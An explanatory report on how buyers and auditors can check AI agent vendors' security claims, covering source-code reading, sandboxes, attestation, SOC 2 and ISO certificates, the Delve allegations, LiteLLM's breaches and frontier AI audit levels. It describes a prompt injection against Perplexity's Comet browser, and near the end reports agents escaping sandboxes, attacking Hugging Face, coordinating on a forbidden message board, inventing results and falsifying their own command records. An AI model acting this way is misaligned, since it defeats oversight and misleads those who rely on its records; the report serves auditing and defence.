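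Searching OpenCode's source for "sandbox" would not have been enough to show whether it isolates commands, because the word there refers to a worktree, a second working copy of the project's files. A worktree keeps changes from two lines of work separate, but it does not stop a command from reading the rest of the computer.

Readers of source code also make mistakes and disagree. Barbaste and colleagues gave the wrong language for Codex's permission rules in the April edition of their study and corrected it in July. They list OpenClaw as having no sandbox, while *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) lists its sandboxing as partial. That paper uses "partial" for protections that cover only some attacks or need extra configuration, so both descriptions may be accurate.

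Access to source code can also end. Google developed Gemini CLI in the open, then announced a move to a successor, Antigravity CLI, whose source it does not publish. In June 2026 it stopped serving Gemini CLI to consumers. Barbaste and colleagues note that they studied the last major open release.

### How quickly a correct description goes out of date

A checked description of software may be out of date within months. When Willison analysed Codex in December 2025, its Linux sandbox relied on two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp. By July 2026, according to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenAI had moved to an isolation program called Bubblewrap and kept Landlock only as a fallback. The statement "Codex has a sandbox on Linux" was true on both dates, but a security team that had tested the old mechanism would have to test again. Barbaste and colleagues had to substantially revise three observations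 from their April edition after three months.

Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, records this drift unusually precisely. He checked every statement about the product against Anthropic's official documentation on 23 August 2026 and again on 12 November. Between those dates, Anthropic added 41 pages to its documentation index and removed 29 (about 15% of those listed in August), leaving 203. The version number rose from 2.1.241 to 2.1.322 over the same 81 days. One page that the handbook cites had been removed from the index but still opened, so an assessor using an old bookmark would have seen no sign that it was no longer listed.

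The handbook also lists 21 widely repeated claims about Claude Code that were wrong, incomplete or the opposite of the truth in November. Secondhand descriptions therefore need checking even when the product's own documentation is good. Soldani also came to distrust automatic summaries after one wrongly stated that three features did not exist. He marks a claim as "unverified" if it can only be checked on a running installation.

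### Written rules that nothing enforces

Companies that use agents also write their own documents, some of which contain security rules. Programmers give Claude Code standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, such as never to read the folder with the passwords. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and identified 870 security-related passages. Claude Code had a built-in control that could apply the same rule without extra code for only about 4 to 16% of these passages, depending on how close the match had to be. For the rest, the company relies on the model to obey the rules unless it writes its own code to enforce them.

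An auditor cannot tell from a CLAUDE.md file or from the agent which rules the software enforces. A company could therefore hand over a file full of sound prohibitions and sincerely believe it had described its controls. Soldani calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control.

Pirch and colleagues tested how well such protections work in four agents of the OpenClaw type: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. These agents run on the user's computer, connect to email, files and calendars, and gain new abilities from skills that strangers write. The researchers treated the language model as an untrusted user of a computer system and checked which standard operating-system protections each agent had. None kept data from different tools apart, so text from a hostile web page shares the model's working memory with the user's instructions. Only NemoClaw fully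 implemented a sandbox or network filtering.

In tests, several of the existing protections failed against attackers with modest abilities, and secure use depended on detailed knowledge and careful configuration. IronClaw, an agent built with security as a main goal, runs tools in a sandbox with a list of permitted web addresses, but only when the agent calls them directly. Tools that it reaches through an MCP server run outside the sandbox. The statement "IronClaw runs its tools in a sandbox" could therefore mislead, because it is true only of some tools, depending on how the user connected them.

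### Testing closed products from outside

When the source code is closed, outsiders can still compare a company's statements with what its product does. This is harder for hosted platforms, because the documentation may describe protection that the customer has to build. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four large vendors and concludes that only OpenAI offers its own sandbox service for agents, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google document sandboxing as guidance for customers. However, its notes also record usage limits for sandbox environments on Google's platform, which makes the distinction less clear. Where the customer builds the sandbox, an assessor learns little about any one deployment by testing the vendor's platform.

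Outsiders have run two well-known tests on Perplexity, an AI search company. In July 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser, examined Perplexity's browser, Comet. When a user asked Comet to summarise a web page, it passed the page's text to its model without properly separating it from the user's request. A prompt injection could therefore make the browser act in accounts where the user was logged in.

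Brave reported the flaw privately, and Perplexity soon released a fix, which Brave found incomplete. In mid-August, Brave's tests suggested the flaw was gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. After further testing, it reported that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack. Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw and had worked directly with Brave to do so.

A black-box test can prove that a fix has failed, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the fix works. Brave knew this flaw better than any other outsider and still concluded too early that it was gone. A buyer who reads "we have fixed the reported vulnerability" should ask who retested the product, when, and with how many variations of the attack. Brave has a commercial interest in a competitor's weaknesses, but anyone with a copy of the browser could repeat its tests.

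The other case concerned Perplexity's crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages. Perplexity publishes its crawlers' names and network addresses so that website owners can recognise and block them. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for a large share of websites, accused Perplexity of also using crawlers that hid their identity. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had listed, with instructions forbidding all automated visitors, and had blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. Perplexity's service could still answer detailed questions about the sites. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked the declared crawler, requests arrived from undeclared addresses, disguised as traffic from an ordinary Chrome browser. It ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read the instructions and stopped.

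Perplexity dismissed Cloudflare's report as a sales pitch, and its spokesperson said the crawler named in it was not Perplexity's. In a longer reply, the company argued that an assistant is not crawling when it fetches a page because a user has asked about it. It also said Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it millions of daily requests from BrowserBase, an outside browser service. Perplexity said it used the service only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

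Perplexity's documentation supports part of this defence by distinguishing the crawler that builds the search index, which follows a site's instructions, from fetches at a user's request, which generally do not. But the published names and addresses are only useful to a website owner if they cover the traffic that Perplexity causes, and by its own account some of that traffic came through another company. The size of the undeclared traffic is disputed, and an outsider without Cloudflare's view of the network could not settle the question. The test with the new websites is harder to explain, because the answers contained material that the declared crawlers could not have fetched.

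### Tying a document to the running machine

Suppose the maker of an email agent writes that its server can connect only to the customer's mail gateway, and publishes source code that contains this restriction. A reader can confirm that the statement matches the source, but the company might be running different code. Outside tests show how the service behaved on a particular day. A vendor can also let customers check which software its servers are running.

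A reproducible build lets outsiders check whether a program was built from the published source. The company publishes the source and the exact versions of all the tools used to build it. Anyone who follows the same build instructions should get an identical file, and so the same hash. If the hash does not match that of the company's program, either the instructions are incomplete (a date stamped into the file is enough to change the hash) or the company built its program from different source.

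The company adds the hash of every software release to a public log that it can extend but not edit without detection, and outsiders monitor the log. If customers' devices refuse any version that is not in the log, the company cannot give one customer a special version without leaving a public trace. It could still release a bad version.

Remote attestation connects the log to a particular machine. As the server starts, a security chip hashes the software the server loads and signs the result with a key that the chip's maker has certified. The customer's device checks the signature and looks for the hash in the log. It then encrypts its data with a key that belongs to that machine, because otherwise the operator could show the signature from a server running the logged software and send the data to a different one.

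Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, uses much of this design. As Apple described it in 2024, the phone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log. Apple promised to publish the software of every production release for inspection, and gave researchers a way to run it on a Mac. It has not offered a fully reproducible build. It published source code for only some components, so researchers have to examine the rest as compiled code, which is slower and easier to get wrong.

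The customer still relies heavily on Apple, which makes the chips, runs the log and writes the phone software that does the checking. But the scheme makes it much harder for Apple to change what its servers do without outsiders being able to notice.

These techniques show which code is running but not whether it is secure. A server with a faulty sandbox produces a valid signature every time it starts, and Apple still offers rewards of up to a million dollars to people who find flaws in Private Cloud Compute. A valid signature also may not mean that a release is what its publisher intended. If Anthropic had signed version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which contained a stray file, the signature would have been valid because the package did come from Anthropic.

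An agent's instructions, tool list and permissions often sit in a database that staff can edit without building a new program. If the vendor in the example added a tool that posts files to the web through the mail gateway, the server's hash would not change. Attestation can support the claim that the deployed agent matches its documentation only if it covers those settings too, and the model may be running on another company's servers.

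In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) propose a way to connect an agent's output to the configuration that produced it. They argue that code signing and package registries establish where a program came from before it runs, while most forms of attestation still trust the machine's operator to report honestly. Neither makes this connection. In their design, a document lists the agent's configuration and the kind of proof required for each part. For calls to an outside model, the proof is a notarised transcript of the encrypted connection, which shows what the provider sent back. Calls with this proof usually took less than three times as long as ordinary calls. They also built a trading agent that supplies proof for each of its decisions.

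The design assumes that the outside services work as their makers specify, so it could not detect if a model provider had quietly swapped one model for another. The operator can also withhold results, as the agent in the email case could leave an email out of its signed log.

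## Certificates, questionnaires and the independence of those who issue them

Few buyers can read a vendor's source code or check which software its servers are running, so most ask for a certificate instead, assuming that someone outside the company has inspected its systems for them. Vendors know this, and most of the agent developers in Staufer and colleagues' index cite at least one compliance standard. How much a certificate adds to the vendor's own word depends on what the outsider examined and who hired them.

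### How an accountant produces a SOC 2 report

American software companies usually offer a SOC 2 report, which follows rules set by the AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States. Strictly speaking, no company passes SOC 2, because the report contains an accountant's opinion on statements the company's own management wrote.

Management first describes the system, including the service, the software and staff behind it, and the controls that protect it. It then signs an assertion that the description is fair and that the controls meet the AICPA's criteria. The five categories of criteria are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the company chooses whether to add the others and which controls to use. To restrict access to its systems, for example, one company may give every administrator a hardware key,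 while another reviews the list of people with access each quarter.

The accountant then tests the controls. Suppose the maker of an email agent lists the control "a second engineer approves every change to the live product". The accountant might ask for a list of the year's changes, pick 25 and check each for an approval. The report lists the tests and any exceptions. The accountant can still give a clean opinion after finding a few exceptions if they are not serious enough to prevent a criterion from being met.

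A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, so the company could have introduced the approval rule that day. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. It comes much closer than most vendor documents to what Zhao and colleagues call an auditable claim, because it has a stated rule, a period and records that someone other than the vendor has inspected. However, the company still supplies the records, and if its list of changes leaves one out, the accountant can't pick that change for the sample.

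Two exclusions are important for AI agents. Companies usually exclude, or "carve out", their subcontractors. If an agent maker rents its model from one company and its servers from another, its report lists both companies, but its accountant tests neither. The report also lists, but does not cover, controls that the customer has to operate, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave or choosing which mailboxes the agent can open. If the customer skips these, the agent may have access to everything even though the vendor's report is clean.

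### What an outsider can learn from a badge

Companies normally show the full report only to customers and serious prospects, under a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else sees a badge on a website. A genuine badge means that an accounting firm gave an opinion on some of the company's controls for some date or period. The badge usually omits the accountant's name, the dates, the products covered, the excluded suppliers and the exceptions, and it does not show whether the opinion was favourable.

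More detailed announcements may not add much. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says that an independent auditor validated the work and that the report is available through the company's trust centre. It does not name the auditor or give the audit's period or scope. These omissions are ordinary practice, but an index maker who records "SOC 2 Type 2: yes" from such a page has learned very little about the product.

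A buyer who obtains the report can find out more. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's advice to companies that rely on these reports, lists what to look for, including which services the vendor excluded, when the testing took place and what has changed since. Vendors often cover the months after the reporting period with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed, so the buyer has only the vendor's word for those months.

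### ISO certificates and questionnaires

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its risks, chooses controls and explains in a "statement of applicability" which of the standard's 93 listed controls it uses. A certification body audits the company's security management system and issues a certificate for three years, with smaller audits in between. Some ISO certificates are easier to verify than a SOC 2 badge, because outsiders can look them up in an online register, IAF CertSearch. Each certificate states its scope, which may be only a single office or product line.

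ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and set rules for how it develops and tests them. The auditor checks that the company has such a process and follows it. A company whose agent fails most prompt injection tests could therefore still be certified, provided the company had identified the risk, decided how to treat it and kept records.

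Many buyers also send vendors a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a standard one with 261 yes-or-no questions on cloud security, and vendors can post their answers in its public register. The register's first level is a self-assessment, while a higher level requires an outside audit. In 2025 the Alliance added a version for AI that includes questions about attacks on models.

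| Document | Who judges | What they judge | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Accounting firm | Design of the company's controls on one date | Only if the company lists a control for it |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Accounting firm | Design and operation of the controls over a period | Only if the company lists a control for it |
| ISO 27001 | Certification body | How the company manages information security | No specific test |
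| ISO 42001 | Certification body | How the company manages AI risks | A risk the company should consider; no set test |
| Cloud Security Alliance self-assessment | The vendor | Its own answers to standard questions | The AI version covers attacks on models; no outside test |

None of these schemes requires an outsider to attack the agent. A company could list "we run a prompt injection test before each release" among its SOC 2 controls, and the accountant would check that the company ran the test before the sampled releases. The accountant would not normally judge whether the test was good or whether the agent did well on it. The Alliance's AI questionnaire covers the subject most directly, but its first level has the least outside checking.

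### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that the accountant did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining certificates, of running a scheme in which accountants did not do this work. According to Inc. (2026), one of Delve's founders said in January that the company had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries, and investors had valued it at $300 million.

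Software of this kind is common and legitimate. It gathers evidence from a company's systems, supplies draft policies and passes the documentation to an auditor. The AICPA's rules require the auditor to be independent and to reach their own conclusions, so the software vendor must not write the auditor's tests or conclusions.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), who describes working for one of Delve's clients, alleges that Delve's platform supplied invented board minutes, ready-made security exercises and a standard list of ten risks, all of which a client could accept with a click. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve then generated the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them. The clients named as having received identical reports include several AI companies, among them Bland, Cluely and Lovable, which makes a tool for building software. Being named doesn't mean that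 a company knew of any fabrication or had poor security.

The supporting evidence varies in strength, and much of it comes from a spreadsheet of client reports that had been publicly accessible. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly the same boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors, and that the auditors' conclusions in all 259 Type 2 reports matched word for word, down to a missing word. Accountants use standard wording for their opinions, so matching conclusions alone prove only that somebody copied a template containing a mistake. Matching tests and results would be much harder to explain, because companies differ in size, suppliers and staff.

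The public trust pages are harder to explain by the use of a template. *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, a commentary by Oliver, an accountant, relays DeepDelver's count that 321 of the 322 trust pages Delve hosted for clients listed the same controls. The pages were public, so anyone could have repeated the count. DeepDelver also describes a trust page that was fully populated before the client had done any work. It claimed a penetration test, although the client had only ever run an automated scan, and it had not changed by the end of the process.

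DeepDelver's most believable statements may be the ones that embarrass DeepDelver's own employer. Nobody had time to rewrite the company's security policies, so it adopted them even though staff knew they were inaccurate and might send them to clients and investors. It also signed with Delve after Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the entire fee had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour, so the company had reason to doubt that it would get what it had been promised.

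Questionnaires can repeat these errors. When staff or software answer a buyer's questions from the company's policies, a false sentence in a policy template leads to a false "yes" on the form, and the person who types it may believe it.

Delve denies the allegations. According to TechInformed, a trade news site, Delve replied on 20 March that it does not conduct audits, that only licensed auditors issue the final reports and that customers may use their own auditor. According to IANS, Delve also denies supplying pre-filled evidence and describes its materials as standard templates. This fairly describes how such platforms should work, but it does not establish whether the auditors tested anything. Four days after its reply, Delve offered its customers free repeat audits, penetration tests and engagement letters from auditors. A client would normally sign an engagement letter, which is the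 contract for an audit, before the work starts.

### What anyone has established

In the coverage described here, most of it from the spring of 2026, no official body confirms the central allegation, that Delve and its auditors knowingly fabricated evidence. Corporate Compliance Insights calls the allegations unproven. The coverage mentions no criminal charge, lawsuit or regulator's finding against Delve, but an inquiry could still be under way, since investigators often work without announcing it.

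The AICPA has responded in general terms. In a notice about an unnamed compliance vendor, it said it would act against any members found to have broken professional standards, according to Lema, a company that sells vendor-risk software. It has also changed how it checks audit firms. Firms in its programme have another firm review their work once every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that the AICPA told these reviewers in a May alert that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs such as implausibly short timelines, they may now compare about five reports from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer should usually class the audits as "nonconforming".

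The article doesn't mention Delve, and the alert is not a finding against the company. The alert does show that the AICPA considers copied SOC 2 audits a real risk across the profession, and that the earlier checks could miss them. A reviewer who opens one file sees a complete report and can detect the copying only by comparing it with another. Buyers can make the same comparison if they hold reports from several vendors who used the same auditor.

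Nobody can derive a rate of false certificates from this case, even if every leaked report were worthless, because the reports all came from one vendor's clients. The law firm concedes in its Mondaq article that there is no way to tell how widespread such practices are. An estimate would require a random sample of reports from many accounting firms, with a second accountant repeating the tests on each.

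### LiteLLM's certificates and its two breaches

LiteLLM became Delve's best-known client because attackers broke into LiteLLM's release process in the same week. Its AI gateway lets developers reach more than 100 models through one interface and holds the access keys for all of them, which makes it an attractive target. The company advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, and Digital Today, citing TechCrunch, reports that it had hired Delve for both.

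On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The versions stole passwords and cloud keys from the machines that installed them. They were online for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). That was long enough to do a lot of damage. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a stolen archive of 153 gigabytes to 2,488 corporate domains.

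LiteLLM then left Delve. Its chief executive announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* (Dholakia, 2026) that LiteLLM would seek both certificates again with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and with independent auditors. His post did not mention Delve.

The March breach is weak evidence about the original certificates. The attackers got in through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically when building its software. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM blamed three of its own practices for making the breach worse: a shared build environment, permanent release passwords, and a setting that always fetched the latest Trivy rather than a fixed version. A demanding auditor might have questioned all three, since SOC 2 covers access, changes and suppliers. But the criteria don't specify how to store a release password or whether to fix the version of a scanner. An honest accountant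 could have tested LiteLLM's listed controls, found that they worked and given a clean opinion a week before the attack.

Later events support this reading. LiteLLM (2026) dates the new SOC 2 report to 8 September. On 21 October attackers broke into the release process again, and LiteLLM later admitted that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" another malicious version. Changing the compliance platform and auditor and doing further security work after the first breach had not prevented a second.

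Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the attack to a master key that somebody had put in a public code repository in May. Staff noticed the exposed keys and marked them for cancellation, but The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes the company's admission that nobody cancelled that one. In October the attacker used the key to reach an experimental agent platform and took an access token from it belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories.

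The key was therefore live and public on the day LiteLLM announced its new report. Whether this reflects badly on the auditor depends on facts that the announcement omits. The audit period may have ended before 27 May, when the key appeared, and the experimental platform may have been out of scope. Even if the audit covered both that date and the platform, the auditor would have checked only a sample. If LiteLLM had to cancel 50 keys during the period and missed one, an auditor who checked ten of them would have had a one in five chance of picking the missed key.

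After the report came out, LiteLLM also weakened a safeguard that had required each release to be approved from an account locked to a particular device. In the week of the attack, it changed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had stolen enough engineers' tokens to do both. A description of the approval rule that was accurate in September would have been wrong by the third week of October.

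### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor for both SOC 2 and ISO certificates. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that tested the effect of a similar arrangement on factories in Gujarat, India.

Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the ordinary system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The state already had rules to limit cosy relationships, including a cap on how many consecutive years an auditor could work for the same factory.

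The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different audit system for two years. In this system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Staff from engineering colleges then revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The researchers arranged re-checks at factories in the ordinary system as well, so that they could compare the two.

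In the ordinary system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particulates (dust and soot), auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, while the re-checks found that 59% were. Across pollutants, auditors reported readings as legal roughly 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks did. In the reformed system, this gap shrank by about 80%, to around 6 points. The factories also began to pollute less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they were emitting, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

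Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more honestly for the factories that did not pay them, so their false readings elsewhere cannot have come mainly from poor equipment or training.

### How far Gujarat carries over to software

The payment arrangement is much the same. A company that wants a SOC 2 report can switch accountants if one is slow or strict. A platform that connects companies with auditors may add to the pressure, because an auditor who upsets it could lose hundreds of clients instead of one. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients went to two audit firms over six months. Delve replies that customers can choose their own auditor and that the firms in its network are widely used.

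But the Gujarat numbers should not be applied to software audits. The gap between 7% and 59% reflects how Indian factories, their auditors and their regulator behaved around 2010. The factories had a strong reason to want false readings because the regulator could fine or close them, while a software company with an exception in its SOC 2 report faces awkward questions from customers. Large accounting firms also have reputations to lose, although this protects less than it seems to. Oliver cites BF Borgers, an accounting firm that US regulators charged over fabricated audit records behind more than 1,500 company filings. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits they examined, but for years little happened.

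The experiment also changed several things together, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or the re-checks had the most effect. This matters for anyone who wants to adopt only one of them. Re-checks without a change in payment would be the easiest to introduce, because the AICPA already runs peer reviews. However, a peer reviewer normally reads the accountant's file, while the engineers in Gujarat went back to the chimney to check the readings.

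Security and pollution measurements differ in how easily they can be repeated. For an ordinary security control, a second accountant could pick the same 25 software changes and look for the same approvals. This would quickly expose an auditor who had tested nothing, and asking the directors whether they had met would catch invented board minutes. Tests of an agent's resistance to prompt injection are harder to repeat than a pollution reading, because two honest testers using different attacks may get different results. A re-check could therefore expose invented results more easily than it could expose a weak test.

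SOC 2 and ISO certification are voluntary, and most AI products have no regulator that could run a fund by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors. The independent audits of leading AI companies that Brundage and colleagues propose face the same difficulty. A group of buyers could try such a fund on a small scale. For example, members of the GovAI Coalition already require vendors to fill in a form, and the coalition plans a quality certification. It could charge every vendor the same fee, assign testers at random and have a second tester repeat one job in five.

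## What auditors learn from inside access, and who controls their reports

An auditor appointed and paid by a common fund has less reason to please the vendor, but still needs better evidence than the vendor's public documents. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot properly verify leading AI companies' security claims from public information. Most outside assessors still rely on public information, but it rarely includes the exact test conditions, evidence that the result would hold under other conditions, or any sign of whether someone softened or withheld bad results.

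Suppose the maker of an email agent reports in its system card that the agent resisted 98% of prompt injections. An outsider can buy the product and try some attacks, but finding a different resistance rate would not refute the figure, because the attacks would be different. To check it, an auditor needs the company's list of attacks, the version it tested, the filters it had switched on and the results of every run. If the company ran the test five times and published only the best result, the auditor could learn of the other four only from internal records.

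Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become less useful as AI improves, because companies may keep their riskiest models for their own use or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. Tests of the public product would miss both. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype "not intended for release", so no customer could have tested it.

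Some of Brundage's co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in companies giving auditors inside access. Their proposal covers only developers of frontier AI, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, which excludes a firm like HubSpot that pays to use OpenAI's models. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of such a firm would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. A small vendor's audit would then depend on another audit that the vendor has no power to commission.

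### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level indicates how much auditors verified themselves and how much they took on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues define four, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The level describes the auditor's work, not the company's security, so an auditor could find, with a high level of assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1 the auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system. The company provides access to several versions, lets the auditor switch off the filters that block some inputs and outputs, and shares a limited number of internal documents. The auditor also interviews a few key staff but takes the company's formal statements largely at face value. The auditor can find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or a glaring inconsistency between two documents, but cannot establish whether staff do what the documents describe.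 Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that other professions might not call this level of review an audit.

At AAL-2, the auditor works for months and relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads release checklists and records of past incidents, and asks staff in several departments how they really make decisions. The auditor also checks that the model being examined is the one the company has deployed. Such an audit should catch careless practice and would have a good chance of finding the four unpublished runs in the example. Its conclusions still depend on the samples being representative and on the company not actively deceiving anyone.

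An AAL-3 audit lasts for years and covers everything the company does. The auditor sees the models' weights and training data, watches major decisions as staff make them, and compares records of computing power with the company's declared training runs, which would reveal a large undeclared run. The auditor assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors involved is honest and competent. The company no longer pays for the audit.

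AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat. Several audit teams with no ties to one another would make unannounced inspections, and logs throughout the company's infrastructure would expose tampering. Auditors would also take sample chips apart to look for hidden changes. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the standard from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. An AAL-4 audit would still rely on well-studied cryptography and could miss an entirely new method of evasion.

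| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

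The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that heavy investment began soon after January. Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models one of the first AAL-1 audits.

Deep access could expose the company's trade secrets to the evaluator, and the evaluator's test questions to the company, which might then train its models to pass them. Companies in merger talks address the first risk with "clean rooms", where a few people read confidential files under strict conditions. Google DeepMind has piloted a way to address the second. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes its researchers as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

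### Why an audit conclusion expires

An auditor might finish testing an email agent on 3 March, when the agent can read one folder and use a mail gateway. On 20 March the vendor gives it a web search tool. Strangers can now attack the agent through text on any web page it opens. The model has not changed, and the audit report is still accurate about the agent as it was on 3 March, but the auditor never tested such attacks.

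Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. A change to the agent's standing instructions or memory, a filter's threshold, or the rule that sends some requests to a cheaper model can have the same effect. Claude Code's version number rose by about one a day in the period Soldani recorded. At that pace, the product would go through more than a hundred versions during a four-month assessment.

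Even a new audit can mislead readers who apply a finding about one part of a company to the whole. The flagship product may be well controlled while a preview for a few customers has fewer safeguards. Two components that are each safe may be unsafe together. A company may protect its public service carefully but leave the model's weights exposed, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards.

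*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes checking each part of a company's systems and practices as often as it changes. Auditors would examine management and incident response once or twice a year, and review a product whenever the company released a major version or had a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest. Each conclusion would have conditions, such as "valid while the agent has no tools beyond those listed here", and would lapse automatically when a condition failed.

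Stating the conditions under which an audit's conclusion holds is useful even without monitoring. If the vendor adds a search tool that the conditions exclude, a customer who sees it can tell that the conclusion no longer applies. But many changes happen on the vendor's servers, where the customer can't see them. Once a short audit ends, the auditor can't see them either, so the customer depends on the vendor to disclose that its favorable report no longer applies. The bridge letters that vendors issue between SOC 2 reports have the same weakness.

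### What evaluators have found inside

Inside access can reveal flaws that the developer did not know about. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent and found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities. OpenAI could not have disclosed these in a system card, even if it wanted to be fully open. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by CAISI and its British counterpart has also led developers to fix other problems.

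Inside access also lets auditors study behaviour that customers never see. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, published a Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 on the agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and much non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of sandboxes, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks the agents ran. The incidents show that a developer can make general statements about isolation even when escapes are known to have occurred.

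The Hugging Face breach offers the best comparison between an inside and an outside account, because OpenAI and its evaluators both published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the evaluators' analysis was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, wrote the evaluators' analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

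The evaluators printed passages of the agents' own reasoning. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, criticizes OpenAI's report for including essentially none. The evaluators also described how agents shared plans on a message board they were not supposed to have and studied ways to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts the evaluators examined, an agent had at least once made the record show a different command from the one it ran. These falsifications were small, but agents made them without being told to, which weakens a transcript as proof of what an agent did.

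Extra time on site changed the findings. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the evaluators ended up spending six days there over three visits. After the first visit, they asked how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them. After the second, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts. Until the third, they also thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of the agents' project, when it was what one of the agents called itself.

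OpenAI's report covers more ground in less depth. OpenAI limited the evaluators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it, so its work does not verify OpenAI's account. Agreement between the two reports is not strong corroboration either, because OpenAI supplied the evaluators' data and says their work informed its own analysis.

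Full access would not have solved every problem, because even an evaluator with the right model and all the records tests it in particular settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said accuracy falls as evaluators move from a model to a system to several agents working together. Buyers mostly want to know about systems and groups of agents.

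### Grading an auditor's independence

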